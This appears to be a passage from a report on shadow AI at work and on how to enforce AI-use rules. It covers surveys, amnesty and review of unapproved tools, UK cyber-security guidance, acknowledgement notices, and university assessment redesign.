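Employees may use unapproved AI tools because the approved ones do not do the job. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Employees may also not know what the approved tool can do. When staff at one Australian organization asked for ChatGPT or Claude, they were told they could turn on some of those models inside Copilot.

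Employees may also think they are using the approved tool when they aren't. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that about 34% of the 2,000 people BlackFog surveyed used free versions of tools their company had approved. Someone who hears that the company has approved ChatGPT could reasonably open a personal account. An employer can prevent this mistake by approving an account instead of a brand, for example "ChatGPT, when you sign in with your work address".

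Age may matter too. In the survey sponsored by IBM, 35% of employees aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI tools, compared with 14% of other employees. Many of the younger employees probably learned to use a particular chatbot before they started working.

An approved assistant also gives the employer a record of what people ask. An employee who would be embarrassed to need help with a simple email may prefer a private account, however good the approved tool is. A promise that managers won't read individual conversations might change that.

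The agency can test whether a better assistant reduces violations by introducing it in a random half of its offices and surveying both halves, as it could to test a block on data.

### What became of 27 shadow systems

An organization that finds an unapproved tool has options besides banning it. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) examines what happened to 27 unapproved systems after their discovery. It draws on 35 interviews, mostly from 2015 and 2016, with developers, users and IT managers at organizations based in Germany or Switzerland.

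| Outcome | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phased out with no replacement | 4 | A recycling firm's on-board computer for its trucks, whose developer went bankrupt |
| Replaced | 11 | A reinsurer's spreadsheet system, which depended on outside consultants |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 | A bank's system for distributing market data |
| Kept, with the business department in charge | 8 | A reinsurer's disaster simulation, which the IT department lacked the expertise to run |

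The organizations kept 12 of the 27 systems. Nearly all the systems they dropped had both technical problems, such as outdated software, and human ones, such as dependence on a single employee. Nearly all the systems they kept had neither. IT departments tended to take over a system when many people used it for important work and the organization had strict IT policies.

Trust affected how one company replaced a planning database that an employee had built. The database's unreliable data had caused serious errors, but the company involved the employee in building the new system instead of treating them as an offender, and so kept their knowledge of the work.

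Fürstenau and colleagues could study only systems that people were willing to discuss, and usually relied on one person's account of each. They described what organizations did but did not test whether another decision would have worked better. Most of the 27 systems were built or bought for a department, so they resemble an AI agent built by an employee more than a free chatbot account.

### Amnesty, review, decision, deadline

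The agency can still use the four outcomes as its possible decisions about an AI tool. To choose among them, it needs to know which tools staff use and why, so it could start with an amnesty. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to make it safe for people to disclose AI use, and says shadow AI is often a sign of unmet need, time pressure or curiosity. It doesn't include any measure of how well this advice works.

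In the amnesty, the agency should ask staff which tool they used, for what task, with what kind of data, and what the approved assistant couldn't do. People will answer vaguely if they expect to lose something by answering. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, the participant who feared new restrictions gave the employer what they called "a beginner-friendly version" of an AI project. The agency can reduce this fear by promising that nobody will lose a useful tool until it has decided whether to allow it, although staff must stop entering client records into unapproved tools immediately. Managers should be able to use the amnesty too. In the Journal of Accountancy's survey, 57% of the employees who had shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools said their direct managers knew.

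An amnesty can protect staff from discipline, but the agency still has duties to its clients. Under the GDPR, an organization that learns of a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The agency therefore needs people ready to assess staff reports before inviting staff to come forward.

Suppose each of the 600 staff who came forward in the earlier amnesty named one tool, and the outside body passed on a list of 45 tools without staff names. If five of those tools account for 510 of the reports, reviewing those five first would cover 85% of the reports. For each tool, the reviewers can ask what data it receives, whether the supplier keeps or trains on that data, and whether the approved assistant could do the same job.

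The agency would phase out a tool that few people need and replace a useful one that handles data badly. If a tool is sound and staff across the agency want it, the IT department can buy the business version and run it. A specialized tool can stay with the department that uses it if the agency registers it and one person in that department is responsible for it.

The agency needs one deadline for itself and another for staff. If it promises to decide on a tool within ten working days and misses the date, it could let staff use the tool with harmless data until it decides, which gives reviewers a reason to hurry. The deadline for staff to stop using the old tool should come after the replacement works. Leaders in several of the Australian organizations restricted public tools only once an approved one was available. After the staff deadline, the agency can block the old tool and apply its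 normal penalties.

Some people will need an exception, such as a blind caseworker whose screen reader doesn't work with the replacement. The exception should name the person who accepts the risk and set a review date. The agency also needs a permanent way to request tools, because staff who expect another amnesty every year have little reason to ask first.

### Britain's guidance on shadow AI

Guidance published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 7 September 2026 takes a similar view. The agency expects shadow AI to persist because staff adopt new services faster than employers can assess them, and it advises organizations to try to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it, Infosecurity Magazine reports. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, said that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended talking openly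 about the tools staff want and setting clear limits on their use.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that, according to the NCSC, staff turn to shadow AI because approved tools don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too strict. The NCSC asks individuals to think about which service they are using before they share work data, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, but it doesn't ask them to stop using AI. The ITPro article describes the guidance as a call for a crackdown, which fits the NCSC's concern about the risks better than its advice on handling staff.

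The NCSC bases its claim that shadow AI is widespread on the 71% figure from Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that open dialogue reduces unapproved use. The case for dialogue is that an employer learns what a block would hide, such as which task the approved assistant can't do. An employer that asks and then changes nothing will probably get fewer honest answers next time.

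### Does it matter what the policy says?

Staff need to know the limits on AI use before they can discuss them. *Chat First, Worry Later*, published in August 2026, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, 103 of whom said their organization had a policy on generative AI. Those with a policy knew slightly more about how ChatGPT handles data and used it for a wider range of tasks. The paper found little difference between policies that limit who may use AI and policies that limit how people use it, and concluded that having a policy mattered more than its type.

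The associations were small. Whether someone had a policy accounted for about 2% of the variation in knowledge and 5% of the variation in the number of uses. Knowledge was poor in both groups. On average, participants correctly judged only 36% of eleven statements about ChatGPT, and 90% wrongly believed that ChatGPT's privacy policy guaranteed the anonymity of their personal information.

The finding about types of policy is even weaker, because it comes from only 103 people, many of whom reported several kinds of restriction. A study that small could miss a substantial difference. It also provides no evidence about complete bans, since all the participants used ChatGPT at work and a ban wasn't among the listed restrictions.

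The researchers measured knowledge and use but didn't ask whether participants followed their organization's policy. They acknowledge that organizations already concerned about privacy may both write policies and employ better-informed staff. The data are also older than the publication date suggests. The researchers collected them in early 2024, when ChatGPT's version for teams was less than a month old, so most participants couldn't have had the business accounts that employers now buy.

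The study gives employers some reason to publish a short, clear policy soon instead of spending a year perfecting one. But it offers no evidence that people will obey it, and the Melbourne survey suggests many won't.

### Warnings that people must acknowledge

An employer can remind people of the rule just as they are about to break it, and still let them continue. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to do this. When it finds an AI agent on someone's computer, it shows a notice that the person has to acknowledge, and records the acknowledgement. One of the Australian organizations used a splash screen that warned staff not to share sensitive data.

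Unlike a block, a notice lets people with a good reason continue, so they have less need to switch to their phones. People who see it also know that the employer is watching, and someone who has acknowledged the rule can't plausibly claim never to have heard of it.

Nobody has shown how much such a notice reduces violations of an AI policy. Canale and Soulis tested whether their program finds agents, but not whether people stop using them after the notice appears. The nearest large study is of web browser warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million of them in 2013 and found that users ignored at most about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Users ignored 33% of warnings about faulty security certificates in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. How well a warning works can therefore depend on its design and on whether people believe it.

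People who keep seeing irrelevant warnings learn to click past them, so the agency's notice, like the narrow block, should appear only when the data loss prevention tool detects a client record.

To measure the effect, the agency could show this notice to a random half of the 1,400 staff the tool flags in a month, then count how many in each half trigger another alert the next month. With 700 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points. The agency currently lets all these uploads through, so the trial would put no additional client at risk. Fewer alerts could still mean that staff had switched to their phones, so the agency would need the anonymous survey as well.

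### Redesign the task

All these measures depend on people choosing to follow the rule. Universities have gone furthest in looking for an alternative, because it is almost impossible to prove that a student used AI to write an essay at home.

*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) divides universities' responses to AI into two kinds. Discursive changes "rely solely on the communication of instructions, rules, or guidelines", as Duke Kunshan University quotes the definition, so they work only if students know, understand and choose to follow the rules. A common example is the traffic light system, in which red means no AI, yellow limited AI and green free use. Structural changes alter the task itself. The paper's examples, as reported in Academica's *Assessment must be redesigned, not just regulated, in the age of AI*, are having students write in class and asking them to explain their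 process aloud.

Suppose an essay is labeled yellow, meaning students may use AI to find ideas but not to write. The examiner can't tell from the finished essay whether a student used AI only for ideas. If each student also answers questions about the argument for ten minutes, the examiner can judge what the student understands, however the essay was written.

Newer tools make the discursive approach harder to defend. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* notes that AI browsers such as Comet can complete an assignment in a university's online learning system without the student's involvement.

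The main disagreement is about whether rules are a useful step or a distraction. Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) calls traffic lights and similar systems helpful first steps. Carrigan (2026) argues that explaining the rules lets people talk openly about AI and develop shared norms, and that clear expectations let institutions target misconduct procedures better. Corbin and colleagues reply, in effect, that staff could spend the time they give to rules on redesign instead. Both can be right, since someone must still explain what students may bring into a redesigned exam, but it would be a mistake to stop at explaining the rules.

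### Sydney's two kinds of assessment

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, sorts its assessments into two kinds. In secure assessments, such as supervised exams and oral or practical tests, staff control any use of AI and can check whether students have the required knowledge and skills. In open assessments, such as essays and projects done at home, students may use AI and teachers help them use it well.

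Allowing AI on open assessments removes a rule that nobody could enforce. It will also reduce recorded violations whether or not students learn more, so the university can judge its approach only by what students can do under supervision.

A university that uses a supervised exam to confirm learning has to require a separate pass in it, because students can otherwise pass the course on open work alone. If open work counts for 60% of the course, the exam counts for 40%, and the pass mark is 50%, a student who scores 90% on the open work already has 54 marks out of 100 and would pass without answering a question in the exam.

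Supervised assessment also takes more staff time. Oral exams for 300 students, with two examiners spending 15 minutes on each student, take 150 hours. Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Exams also need rooms, supervisors and adjustments for students with disabilities, and remote students may be unable to attend. Sydney's division limits these problems because not every assignment has to be secure.

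Another objection is that supervised tasks are less realistic. An engineer designs a bridge over months, with software and colleagues, and a two-hour exam can't test that. Sydney keeps such projects as open assessments, but a good project then provides weaker evidence of what the student can do alone. The university has to decide which abilities graduates need without AI, and test those under supervision.

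Pressure to act quickly can also lead to token redesign. In material for its teachers, York University (2026) warns that institutional demands can reward the appearance of change over its substance. For example, a department might rename its essays "open" and change nothing else.

### Redesign at the agency

If the agency builds the approved assistant into its case system, caseworkers no longer have to copy a client's record elsewhere to get a summary. The approved route becomes the quickest, so fewer people have a reason to break the client records rule.

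Similarly, the letter program could insert payment dates and amounts directly from the client's file and have the assistant write only the text around them, so that AI could no longer invent those details. If each check then took two minutes instead of six, a caseworker with 25 letters a day would spend 50 minutes on checks instead of two and a half hours. The program could also record which letters the assistant drafted, so staff wouldn't have to declare them. It would still miss a letter that someone drafted with AI on a phone and retyped.

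The agency may not even need the disclosure rule. If the rule is meant to catch mistakes, and every letter now goes through the same check, it matters less who or what wrote the first draft. But if clients have a right to know this, the rule has to stay.

Redesigning the work costs money before it saves any, and software that locks the content of letters takes away caseworkers' discretion. A caseworker writing to a claimant with a learning disability, for example, needs to be able to simplify the explanation. The agency should therefore lock the facts in a letter but let caseworkers reword the explanation.

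### Which enforcement suits which rule

| Kind of rule | Enforcement that suits it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Supervision, for a short task in a controlled place; redesign the task elsewhere | Obstacles and a direct request cut AI use in one online experiment by about two-fifths; Italians searched for ways around a national block; no measured results from company bans |
| List of approved tools | A good approved tool, amnesty and quick review, then a deadline | Netskope found a smaller share of AI users on personal accounts, though probably more people; no controlled trial |
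| Limits on data | A block or notice triggered by the data itself; an approved assistant inside the system that holds the data | Mostly reasoning; detection tools find some violations, but nobody has published the effect on the total |
| Disclosure rule | A required field where people submit the work, automatic records, and no penalty for honest declarations | About 0.1% of papers in a broad sample of journals disclosed AI use, against 40% and 64% at two computer science conferences that gave authors a place to do it; the fields also differ |
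| Duty to check output | Checks on the result, such as whether a cited case exists; facts inserted directly from records | Courts and conferences have caught many invented sources, but court cases keep rising and nobody knows the rate per filing |
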